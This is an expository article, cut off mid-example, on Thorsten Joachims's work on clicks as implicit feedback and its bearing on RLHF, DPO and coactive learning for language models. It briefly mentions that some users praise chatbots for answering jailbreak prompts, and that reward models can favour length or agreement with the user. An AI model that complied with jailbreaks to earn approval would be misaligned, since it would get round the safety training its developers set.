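# Thorsten Joachims on implicit feedback and what it implies for learning from human feedback

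## What Joachims found out about clicks as evidence of preference

Thorsten Joachims is a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how machines can learn what people want from their behaviour. He joined the Cornell faculty in 2001, when search engines were just starting to collect data on clicks. In *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims*, which marked his 2020 Innovation Award from the data-mining society SIGKDD, he called learning from human behaviour a "long-running thread" of his work. By 2026 he was also Cornell's vice provost for AI strategy, according to the local news report *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026).

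Most of Joachims's data is implicit feedback, the evidence of preference that people leave through ordinary use of a system, such as clicking a result or editing a text. Explicit feedback is a judgment people give when asked, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. His work matters for language models because developers train these on records of human choices too, and a choice reflects the circumstances in which someone made it as well as the merits of what they chose.

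### How language models learn from choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers need this method because nobody can write down a function that captures what people want from an answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

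In the standard pipeline the developer starts with a model that already follows instructions and has it write two answers, y and y', to the same prompt. A person reads both and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, R. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

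P(y' preferred to y) = σ(R(y') − R(y))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning; a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting R to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Reward Models*, a WalkingLabs course page, gives the quantity to minimise as the average of −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). In the last step, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly on R, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its output for a given input.

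Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant that trains the language model directly on the human choices, without a separate reward model. It uses the same pairs and the same formula, but replaces R(y) with β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the choices are evidence that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good. Lambert makes the same point about the data, noting that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative on the screen and that both may be wrong. Joachims reached a very similar view of clicks in 2002.

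### The 2002 paper: a click is a comparison

At that time, most methods for tuning a search engine with machine learning needed experts to judge which documents were relevant to which queries. That was expensive, and ordinary users rarely volunteer such judgments. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims proposed using the logs that search engines keep anyway, which record, for each query, the ranking the engine returned and the links the user clicked.

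Joachims argued against treating each click in such a log as a vote for the page. He started from data on LASER, an experimental search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER had run three ranking methods that differed substantially in quality by people's subjective judgments. But over roughly 1,400 queries, the average position of the clicked links was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, and these differences were well within the error margins of about one position either way. He attributed this to users scanning only the first ten or so links and clicking on whichever looked most promising, however good or bad the links were overall. Even the best document for a query would have practically no chance of a click if it were ranked 10,000th.

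What a click does support is a comparison. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, illustrate the rule with a list of seven results on which a user clicks numbers 1, 3 and 5. If the user reads from the top, they passed over result 2 on the way to result 3, and they passed over 2 and 4 on the way to 5. So there is some evidence, possibly noisy, that

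- 3 is more relevant than 2,
- 5 is more relevant than 2,
- 5 is more relevant than 4.

The click on result 1 gives no comparison, since there was nothing above it to skip. Results 6 and 7 give none either, because the user may never have looked at them. The three comparisons are only relative, so all seven results could be excellent or all could be useless.

Standard learning algorithms of the day expected labels such as "relevant" and "not relevant", so Joachims built one that takes pairs, the Ranking SVM (for support vector machine). It scores a document d for a query q with a weighted sum of features, w·Φ(q,d), such as how many words the query and the title share or whether Google put the page in its top ten. For every pair in which the user preferred document i to document j, training asks for

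w·Φ(q,dᵢ) ≥ w·Φ(q,dⱼ) + 1 − ξ

where ξ is the amount by which the algorithm misses the target on that pair. Training keeps the sum of the misses small and the weights small. A reward model under Bradley-Terry fits the same kind of data in nearly the same way. Both methods learn a score from its differences alone, and they part mainly in how they penalise a pair that comes out in the wrong order. Joachims was writing about search, years before anyone applied RLHF to language models, and the comparison is not his.

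Every pair produced by the extraction rule ranks a lower-placed result above a higher-placed one, so an algorithm could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. Joachims added 50 artificial pairs for each clicked document, ranking it above documents drawn at random from the candidates, to stabilise the result and keep the learned ranking fairly close to the original ones. The penalty on drift in RLHF serves much the same purpose.

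To test the method, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that pooled the results of five others. About 20 researchers and students in an AI group at the University of Dortmund used it for their ordinary searches. After collecting 260 queries with clicks, he trained the Ranking SVM and compared its ranking with others by merging two rankings at a time into one list. A user reading down the list always saw almost equal numbers of links from each ranking, without knowing which links came from which. Users clicked more links from the learned ranking on 29 queries, more from Google's on 13, and equally many from each or none on 46. The learned ranking also got more clicks than MSNSearch's on 18 queries and fewer on 4, and more than a simple pooling of the engines' top results on 21 and fewer on 9. All three differences were statistically significant. The users were a small group with similar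 interests, and the learned weights reflect that (pages from the scientific index CiteSeer got a bonus), but Joachims saw the fit to a particular group as an advantage of the method.

The scheme depends on people reading from the top and looking at what they skip. In 2002 Joachims had no direct evidence that they did.

### Watching where people look

The 2005 study supplied that evidence. Joachims worked with Laura Granka, Bing Pan, Helene Hembrooke and Geri Gay, most of them from communication and information fields. They recorded the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates searching with Google. Each student got the same ten tasks. Five asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students chose their own queries and did not know the researchers cared about the results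 page.

The first phase had 34 students, 29 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. The second had 22, with usable data from 16. In the second phase, a server between the students and Google showed one group the results in their original order (normal), another group the results with the top two exchanged (swapped), and a third group the whole page in reverse order (reversed). None of the students noticed the changes. Five separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their snippets looked (the title, extract and address that Google displays), without seeing Google's order. When two judges both preferred one of two snippets from the first phase, they agreed on which was better 89.5% of the time.

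The students mostly read from the top. They reached the first two results almost at once, took a while to get to the third, and looked at the first five or six fairly thoroughly before scrolling. Before a click on result 3, they had looked at result 2 in 82.6% of cases and at result 1 in 73.9%. They looked at the result just below a click only about half the time. So the assumption behind the 2002 rule is only roughly right. Before a click on result 5, the students had looked at result 2 in just 63.6% of cases, though the tracker missed some glances.

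Relevance also affected where students clicked. When the order of the results was reversed, students looked further down the page, and the average position of their clicks moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. They were evidently not clicking blindly on the top link, so a click does carry information about the result.

### Why a click is not a vote

The study separates several influences on a click that have nothing to do with the quality of the page that receives it.

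Position bias is the tendency of higher-placed results to get more looks, and so more clicks, whatever their quality. The 2005 paper does not use the term, but its eye-tracking data shows the behaviour. Users looked most at the top two results, and their attention dropped sharply after the sixth, roughly where the screen ended. They often did not look at the result at rank eight, so the lack of a click there does not show that they rejected it, even though an absolute reading of clicks would treat it that way.

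Trust bias is the tendency to click a highly placed result because the user trusts the system's ordering. Students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This could be because Google usually puts the better page first, so the researchers compared cases where the judges preferred the first result with cases where they preferred the second. The counts below exclude searches in which the student clicked both results or neither.

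| Condition | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If order had no influence, the better result would get the same share of clicks in either position. In the normal condition, it got 19 of 20 clicks when it appeared first and 2 of 7 when it appeared second. In the swapped condition, it got 15 of 16 and 7 of 17. A click on the top result is therefore weak evidence that it is better than even the result just below it.

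It is less certain that trust is the cause. Joachims and colleagues concluded in 2005 that users have substantial trust in the search engine. In the longer journal version, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues state only that position substantially influences clicks, and offer trust as a conjecture. That caution seems right, because in the first phase, students who clicked result 1 had looked at result 2 beforehand in only 56.8% of cases. Some of what looks like trust may be people taking the first acceptable result without comparing it to others.

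The third influence is the quality of the surrounding results. Judges ranked the pages, with 1 as the best, and the researchers averaged the ranks of the pages that students clicked. In the 2005 analysis the average was 2.67 in the normal and swapped conditions and 3.27 in the reversed one. The 2007 version compares only the normal and reversed conditions and reports a smaller but still significant gap, 2.10 against 2.45. Students clicked on worse pages when the list was worse. A click is therefore weaker evidence of a page's quality in a poor list than in a good one, and a system that counts clicks as votes will overrate mediocre pages that appear among worse ones.

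Correcting an absolute reading of clicks for these biases would require knowing how much each user trusts the search engine and how good the list of results was, and Joachims and colleagues point out that both are hard to measure. The 2005 study took the simpler approach of looking for comparisons that the biases mostly don't distort. Later work by Joachims and others models such biases formally and reweights the data to offset them.

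### Which comparisons hold up

The researchers tried several rules for turning clicks into pairs and checked how often each rule's pairs agreed with a judge's preference. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The table applies each rule to the list with clicks on 1, 3 and 5. The last rule depends on timing, so the example assumes the user clicked 3 first, then 1, then 5.

| Rule | Pairs in the example | First phase | Normal | Swapped | Reversed |
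|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click beats every skipped result above | 3>2, 5>2, 5>4 | 80.8% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Last click beats every skipped result above | 5>2, 5>4 | 83.1% | 89.7% | 77.9% | 84.6% |
| Click beats a skipped result directly above | 3>2, 5>4 | 82.3% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Click beats an unclicked result directly below | 1>2, 3>4, 5>6 | 84.1% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 1>3, 5>3, 5>1 | 67.2% | 75.0% | 36.8% | 28.6% |

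The first rule, the one from 2002, did well. Its accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. Over the whole second phase, it agreed with judges who read the snippets 83.1% of the time, about as often as those judges agreed with one another (82.5%). When judges read the actual pages instead, the rule agreed with them 78.2% of the time and they agreed with one another 86.4% of the time, which suggests that clicks partly measure how promising the snippet looked.

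The rule is reliable because of the pairs it leaves out. It infers a preference only when a user skipped a higher result and clicked a lower one, so trust in the order cannot have produced the preference. It compares only results from the same list, so a poor list does not inflate how relevant its results appear. It handles position bias less completely, because it assumes the user saw every result above the click. It also yields no preferences about pages the engine never displayed.

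The fourth rule shows how a comparison can go wrong while looking accurate. It has the best score in the first phase, but its pairs always confirm the order that Google had already chosen, and Google's order was mostly good. The rule would be 62.4% accurate even if users blindly clicked the top link every time. Its accuracy was lower when the researchers changed the order, at 66.7% in the swapped condition and 70% in the reversed one. The last rule assumed that people click on better and better results as they go, and in the reversed condition its pairs were wrong more often than right. A comparison is therefore good evidence of preference only if the person weighed both options and the presentation did not settle the outcome in advance.

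In 2007 the researchers extended the analysis to people who rephrase a query and search again. About 40% of the queries in the second phase received no click, so counting clicks as votes would yield no data for them. But when a student clicked nothing, rephrased, and then clicked a result, the judges preferred that result to the top one from the abandoned search 83.9% of the time when judging snippets and 85.4% when judging pages. When the comparison was with a result the student had skipped in an earlier search with clicks, the judges preferred the clicked result only about 70% of the time by snippet, and no more often than chance in the reversed condition. Joachims and colleagues suspect that memory is the problem, because the earlier list is no longer on the screen. Chatbot users also rephrase requests when an answer disappoints them, so the first finding suggests a signal developers could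 look for in conversation logs, although the researchers didn't test it there.

Only five students in each of the swapped and reversed conditions had usable eye data, and the margins of error there run from about 7 percentage points for the best-supported rule to more than 27 for the worst. The researchers calculated those margins as if every pair were independent, though they acknowledge that pairs from the same search are not. All the participants were young, educated and used to searching with one particular engine, so the exact accuracies would probably differ for other people and other systems. The finding that order changes clicks is still well supported, because the researchers changed the order themselves.

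### Users as people who decide

By 2007, Joachims and colleagues had a theory to go with their rules. They interpreted clicks as economists interpret purchases under the theory of revealed preference, inferring what people value from what they choose among the available options. They qualified this with a finding from research on bounded rationality, that people often act before they have looked at every option because looking takes effort.

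Joachims later made this the subject of a talk, *Learning from Rational Behavior*. In the abstract, Joachims (2014) argues that a system which learns from its users must account for how they decide, what motivates them and what they are able to do, and that its designer should work on the interaction as well as the algorithm. For instance, a system might invite the user to improve its proposal and then learn from the improvement, an approach that he and his co-authors call coactive learning. He gave another version a year later, *Learning from Rational(\*) Behavior*, with a footnote to the title that reads "Restrictions apply. Some modeling required." In that version, Joachims (2015) objected to learning models that misrepresent the user as a "labeling subroutine", a component that returns correct labels on demand.

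RLHF already contains a simple model of the user. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a choice between two answers as a noisy measurement of their difference in quality, and it has no term for which answer came first, how much of each the person read, or what they expected to find. Lambert notes that the opening of an answer can have a disproportionate influence on the choice, and that people tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with their own views. A reward model that fits the formula to such choices will count all of these as quality. On Joachims's principle, the remedy is to first explain how and why people chose as they did, then build that explanation into the learning algorithm.

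## Learning from comparisons and edits instead of scores

Joachims drew comparisons from click logs, which covered only results the search engine had happened to show. A system in live use can also choose what to compare next, and in 2009 Joachims and Yisong Yue, then also at Cornell, worked out how a search engine could make that choice. In Joachims's later work, the user makes part of the choice by improving on what the system proposes.

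### Dueling bandits

In an ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm picks one option in each round and receives a numerical reward. It must divide its rounds between options it knows little about and the one that has done best so far. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, argued that position bias makes clicks a poor source of rewards. In their dueling bandits problem, the algorithm picks two options in each round and observes only which one wins. For a search engine, the options are ranking methods. The engine merges the results of two methods into one list, much as Joachims had done to test Striver, and users' clicks determine the winner.

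Yue and Joachims assumed that each method has a value that nobody observes, and that its chance of winning a duel depends on the difference in value. Their assumption allows the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the simpler case of a fixed set of options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They pointed out that people can reliably say that A tastes better than B, but that it is hard to get them to score taste on an absolute scale. They also assumed the options have a single order from best to worst, which rules out cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

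Yue and Joachims's algorithm starts from one ranking method, shifts its weights slightly in a random direction, and runs a duel between the old version and the new. If the new version wins, the algorithm moves the weights that way. Its regret is the share of users who would have preferred the best possible method to the ones they got. Yue and Joachims proved that average regret over T rounds has an upper limit proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving the limit takes 16 times as many duels. The limit also grows with the square root of the number of weights. Their simulated search engine had 367 weights, whereas a language model has billions, and random steps are a slow way to search such a large space.

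### Letting the user supply the better option

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) have the algorithm propose only one of the two options being compared. In coactive learning, the user supplies the other, an improvement that need not be the best possible answer. If a search engine lists A, B, C, D and the user clicks B and D, the system infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. A user also supplies an improvement by correcting a few words of a machine translation, or by passing over a recommended film and renting another.

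The theory needs a measure of how good the improvements are. Let R\*(y) be the value of the proposal y to the user, ȳ the user's improved version, and y\* the best possible answer. The feedback is α-informative if

R\*(ȳ) − R\*(y) ≥ α · (R\*(y\*) − R\*(y)) − ξ

Suppose a draft is worth 2, the user's edit raises it to 4, and the best possible text is worth 10. The edit has gained 2 of the 8 possible points, so α is 0.25 and the slack term ξ is not needed. If the edit had instead lowered the draft's value to 1, the change would be −1 rather than the +2 that α = 0.25 requires, so ξ would have to be 3. The system never receives these values, and the algorithm does not require α as an input.

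The simplest coactive algorithm scores each option with a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x,y), and shows the top scorer. After each improvement it adds φ(x,ȳ) − φ(x,y) to the weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that its average regret, now measured as value lost to the user, is at most

(1/αT)·Σξ + 2R‖w\*‖/(α√T)

where R limits the length of the feature vectors and w\* stands for the user's true weights. The second term halves with every fourfold increase in rounds. It contains neither the number of options nor the number of weights, because the user's improvements tell the algorithm which way to move. In the longer journal treatment, *Coactive Learning* (2015), Shivaswamy and Joachims added an algorithm whose total regret grows only logarithmically under stricter assumptions about the loss.

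Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether real behaviour yields improvements, using the eye-tracking study's records of 16 students. For each task, they took the first list of results a student had seen and moved everything the student clicked during the task to the top. The new list was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%, according to the judges' relevance rankings. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the list did not change. The preferences stayed accurate when the researchers had swapped or reversed Google's results.

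### From search rankings to chatbots

Joachims (2023) made the link to language models in the title of an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Learning from Pairwise Preferences: From Search Rankings to ChatBots*. The recording lists Yue and Josef Broder, two of his co-authors on dueling bandits, as fellow speakers. A year later, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), with Joachims as senior author, explained the connection in full in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*.

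They observe that conventional RLHF can be viewed as dueling feedback, since the model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. In the coactive version, the model writes a draft, such as a reply to a customer's complaint, and the employee who has to send it fixes what is wrong. The edit implies that the new text is better than the draft, and it takes no extra labelling effort. The edited reply is probably not ideal, so the developer treats it only as the winner of a comparison, not as a perfect example. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues also studied edits to a writing assistant's drafts that year, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), and noted that people edit to suit their own taste as well as to correct errors.

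The 2012 guarantee covered only linear scores. Tucker and colleagues extended it to any method that learns from pairs:

average regret ≤ (1/αT)·Σξ + Δ/(αT)

Δ is the method's total loss on the pairs, where each wrongly ordered pair counts by the difference in value between its two texts. By the definition of α, the draft falls short of the best possible text by at most 1/α times the user's improvement, plus a noise term; in the example above, 8 = 4 × 2. The system showed the draft because it scored that text at least as high as any other, including the one the user then wrote. Each genuine improvement therefore means the system had the two texts in the wrong order, and the loss on that pair equals the improvement. Summed over all rounds, the improvements equal Δ. If Δ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, average regret shrinks until only the noise term is left.

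That term can be large because it is also divided by α. With α at 0.25, an average slack of half a point allows a lasting shortfall of two points. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that no one can calculate Δ in advance for a large neural network. They use the theorem mainly to decide what a good algorithm should minimise.

Their algorithm, CoRLL, works as follows:

1. For a given prompt, the current model writes k candidate answers.
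2. The system shows the user the candidate with the highest value of β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the quantity that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score.
3. The user returns an improved version.
4. The system stores the two texts as a pair, with the user's version as the winner.
5. When enough pairs have accumulated, typically 64, the system makes one DPO update and continues with the new model.

The theorem requires the system to show its highest-scoring text, but no one can search every possible text, so steps 1 and 2 approximate that search. In a small test on film reviews, raising k from 1 to 3 clearly helped, and raising it further added little. The large experiments used k = 1 to save computing power.

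### An expert model in place of users

Collecting edits from people would have cost too much, so Tucker and colleagues simulated the users. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant. For each task, they first trained an expert model with DPO on existing preference data and used the expert's implicit reward as the true value R\*. In the main coactive condition, the expert wrote five answers to each prompt, and the simulator returned the one that improved on the draft the least. If none was better than the draft, the simulator usually skipped the update. In a noisy condition, it returned the best of the five anyway, as if it were an improvement. In the dueling condition, the model being trained wrote two answers, and the expert's reward picked the better one without error.

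GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from, and also judged which of the two was closer to the expert's answer. GPT-4 made each comparison in both orders, to cancel any position bias.

| Task | Share of comparisons won | Coactive | Noisy coactive | Dueling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Better answer | 0.6735 | 0.6730 | 0.5595 |
| Summaries | Closer to the expert | 0.8530 | 0.8340 | 0.7505 |
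| Assistant | Better answer | 0.5875 | 0.5894 | 0.5440 |
| Assistant | Closer to the expert | 0.9240 | 0.8745 | 0.8280 |

Coactive feedback performed better throughout. As the drafts became harder to improve, the share of pairs in which the worse answer was marked as better rose above 35% on summaries and 45% on the assistant task, but this noise barely affected the quality of the answers.

The simulation's design favours coactive feedback, however. In the dueling condition the expert only chose between two texts the learner had written, while in the coactive condition the expert, a model already trained for the task, wrote an entire answer that the learner was then trained to make more probable. Some of the advantage may therefore come from imitating a better writer. This could also explain much of the tolerance for noise, since even a pair that wrongly prefers the worse answer trains the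 learner towards the expert's text. The wrong pairs were also only mildly wrong, because the simulator always returned the best of the five failed attempts. A real user who introduces a factual error could do more damage.

In the theory, users do contribute better text, and a skilled employee may well write better replies than the model. Tucker and colleagues also tested a condition closer to ordinary editing, in which the expert rewrote only the last few words of the draft. The model improved on both tasks, even when the expert changed just five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a summary. But the win rates in the table compare dueling feedback only with whole answers from the expert. In the film-review test, where the researchers could vary α, the lowest-quality coactive feedback was only competitive with dueling feedback. How much real edits would help depends on their quality, which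 can't be determined with simulated users.

### REBEL uses the size of the difference

DPO uses only which text in a pair won. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which Joachims wrote with nine co-authors, also uses how much better the winner scored. It addresses how best to train a language model on the scores of a reward function r that the developer already has, such as a trained reward model. The usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), keeps four large models in memory and is sensitive to small details of its implementation.

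REBEL starts from a known result. If a developer wants higher reward but penalises drift from the current model πₜ, the ideal next model multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η·r), where η sets the size of the step, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. It is the same for any two answers to one prompt, though, so it disappears when one subtracts the equation for y′ from the equation for y. That leaves a quantity that training can drive towards zero:

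( (1/η)·[ln(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − ln(π(y′)/πₜ(y′))] − [r(y) − r(y′)] )²

The first bracket measures how much the odds of writing y rather than y′ have changed in the new model, and the second is the difference between the two answers' rewards. If y scores 2 points more than y′ and η is 0.5, those odds should grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

When 2.8-billion-parameter models summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO's. A version of DPO trained on the same reward model's choices, but without the margins, reached 63.1%, which suggests that the margins are useful. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL reached 78.1% and PPO 77.6%, a gap smaller than the variation between REBEL's own training runs. REBEL's clearer advantage is its simplicity, as it ran faster than PPO and used less memory. Gao and colleagues also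 extend the method to preferences that run in cycles, which the 2009 work on dueling bandits had excluded.

None of this corrects biased feedback. The subtraction removes any error that a reward model makes equally on both answers to a prompt. But if the reward model gives longer answers extra points, that bonus remains in the difference, and REBEL will train the language model to write longer answers. The method improves optimization but still depends on accurate rewards.

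### Users who accept, complain or just read

A user may also accept a draft without checking it. CoRLL then has two identical texts, which give DPO nothing to learn from. In the theory, if the accepted draft is worth 2 when 10 was possible, the regret for that round is 8, and the feedback needs a slack of 2 at α = 0.25. Dividing the slack by α also gives 8, so the guarantee does not limit the regret for that round. If every user accepted every draft, the model would not change.

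Partial checking seems more likely, and it would skew what the model learns. People fix the errors they notice, such as a clumsy sentence or a misspelled name, and leave false claims that sound right. The model would get better at avoiding visible faults, but nothing would train it to avoid hidden ones. In the experiments, a skipped update meant that the expert had tried five times and failed to do better, whereas in practice it may mean that nobody read the draft. A developer who logged every acceptance as approval would repeat the mistake of treating every click as an endorsement of the result.

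In chat, dissatisfied users usually complain or rephrase their request instead of editing the answer. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, argue that a model can recognise such reactions even when it fails at the task, which would let it learn from past conversations without further labelling. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this feedback in two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Late in long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, nearly all of it negative. But when GPT-4o-mini sorted messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither, it was right only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

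Liu and colleagues first trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. With the LMSYS data, Vicuna did no better on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and its score on WildBench, a harder set drawn from real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved on MT-Bench with either collection. Praise is a doubtful signal because some users praise a model for answering "jailbreak" prompts, which they write to get around its safety training.

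Next, the researchers used the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrite each criticised answer in light of the complaint, and trained the smaller models on the rewrites. As a baseline, they trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the original request alone. Compared with that baseline, using the complaints in the WildChat data raised MT-Bench scores from 6.38 to 6.86 for Vicuna and from 5.77 to 6.32 for Mistral. But it lowered WildBench scores from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral.

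One likely reason is that a complaint often adds information missing from the first request. On LMSYS, a reward model preferred the rewritten answer to the fresh one 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Training on the rewrites teaches a model to guess at wishes the user has not stated. Liu and colleagues suggest this may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Edits could cause the same problem. If an employee adds a delivery date that only the employee knew, a model trained to prefer the edited reply may learn to make up dates.

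These results count against assuming that any logged reaction can be treated as a clean preference. They do not refute coactive learning, because the chat users supplied complaints and a second model had to guess what a better answer would look like.

Many users give no explicit feedback, but how they read an answer can still indicate what they prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers, and used webcams to track their gaze, as they questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics. In 695 tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Reward models that used only the text predicted the choice correctly about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer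 they preferred and to read further into it.

The gain is probably somewhat smaller than that. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all the data, including the cases they later used to test the model, which can inflate accuracy. Accuracy was 61% with all the features included. The model also learned from the workers' stated preferences, so for now the method supplements explicit feedback rather than replacing it.

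Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used mouse data without gaze raised it by 0.35, more than the 0.19 from mouse and gaze together, although the combined model had predicted preferences more accurately. The workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11, but those came with no measure of confidence, so the researchers used a different training method for them. An ordinary reward model can score any new text, but their preference model needs a record of someone reading it, so developers would have to show people new answers in every round of training.

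## Correcting for feedback that is missing or mistaken

Joachims's early rules kept only comparisons that contradicted the displayed order, which left the data lopsided. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) instead keeps every click and gives it a weight.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of a look

They start from the examination model, in which a user clicks a result only after looking at it and judging it relevant. The chance of a look depends only on the result's position k:

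P(click) = pₖ · P(relevant)

Here pₖ is the propensity, the probability that the user looked and so could give feedback. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) counts each click as 1/pₖ clicks. Suppose a search engine shows two results equally often. One is at the top, where every user looks, and gets 50 clicks. The other is further down, where a quarter of users look, and gets 20. The weighted counts are 50/1.0 = 50 and 20/0.25 = 80, so the lower-ranked result is probably better.

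The weights let a developer estimate how well a new ranking would have served past users, including with relevant results they never saw. Joachims and his co-authors measure the cost of a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. Let r(y) be 1 if result y is relevant to the user and 0 if not, and let o(y) be 1 if the user looked at it and 0 if not. The estimated cost is

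Σ o(y) · r(y) · rank(y) / p(y)

where rank(y) is the result's position in the new ranking and p(y) is its propensity in the old one. Averaged over many users, o(y) equals p(y), because that is what a propensity is. Each term therefore averages p(y)·r(y)·rank(y)/p(y) = r(y)·rank(y), and the sum averages the true cost. The cancellation requires every relevant result to have had some chance of a look. Results without a click add nothing to the sum, so nobody has to decide whether the user rejected them or overlooked them.

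An unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one case. A click at a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 clicks, even if it was an accident. In simulations, a Ranking SVM trained with these weights kept improving as it got more clicks, and approached the quality of one trained on complete manual ratings. The unweighted version did better when clicks were few, but hardly improved with more. The usual remedy for the instability is clipping, which raises any propensity below a threshold to that threshold. This makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased.

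### Measuring propensities by swapping results

The researchers needed only the ratios between propensities, since multiplying them all by a constant does not change which ranking comes out best. To find a ratio, the search engine sometimes swaps the results at two positions. If users click a result in 20% of searches when it is first and in 5% when it is sixth, the sixth position's propensity must be a quarter of the first's, because the result is equally relevant in both positions.

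Joachims and colleagues tried this on a full-text search engine for the preprint site arXiv. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. The estimated propensities fell to about 0.12 of the top position's. They then trained a ranking on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days and compared it with other rankings in merged lists, as Joachims had done with Striver.

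| Weighted ranking compared with | More clicks | Fewer clicks | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| A ranking trained on the same clicks without weights | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences were statistically significant, although the propensity model was crude and the training data small.

Swapping results gives some users a worse page. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, by Agarwal, Zaitsev, Joachims and colleagues (2019), avoids this by using logs from several ranking methods, which will often have already put the same result in different places.

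### When the click itself is mistaken

IPS corrects for clicks that are missing because users didn't look at the result. Trust bias adds clicks on irrelevant results, and weighting those clicks more heavily only increases the error.

Joachims and his co-authors proved in 2016 that, with enough data, propensity weighting can find the best ranking despite some mistaken clicks. Suppose that users who look at a relevant result click it with probability ε⁺, and users who look at an irrelevant one click it with a lower probability ε⁻, wherever it appears. After weighting, a result that is relevant to a share γ of users gets an average of ε⁻ + (ε⁺ − ε⁻)γ clicks per display. This average differs from γ, but it rises with γ in the same way at every position, so the best ranking still scores highest. They also wrote that propensity weights could account for trust bias, which turned out to be wrong.

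Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, a mostly Google team without Joachims, let the error rates vary with position:

P(click) = pₖ · (εₖ⁺γ + εₖ⁻(1 − γ))

Swapping results cannot separate these quantities, so they used an algorithm that guesses which results users looked at and found relevant, re-estimates the rates from those guesses, and repeats. In logs from Gmail and Google Drive, users who looked at a relevant result nearly always clicked it, whatever its position. Users mistakenly clicked irrelevant results much more often near the top, which fits the findings of Joachims's eye-tracking study.

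An invented example shows why IPS cannot fix this. A search engine shows results A and B 200 times each. A is relevant to 20% of users and B to 50%, and anyone who looks at a relevant result clicks it. A is at the top, where all users look at it and 50% of those who find it irrelevant click anyway. B is lower down, where 50% of users look at it and only 10% of those who find it irrelevant click.

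| Count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 120 | 55 |
| Clicks weighted by IPS | 120 | 110 |
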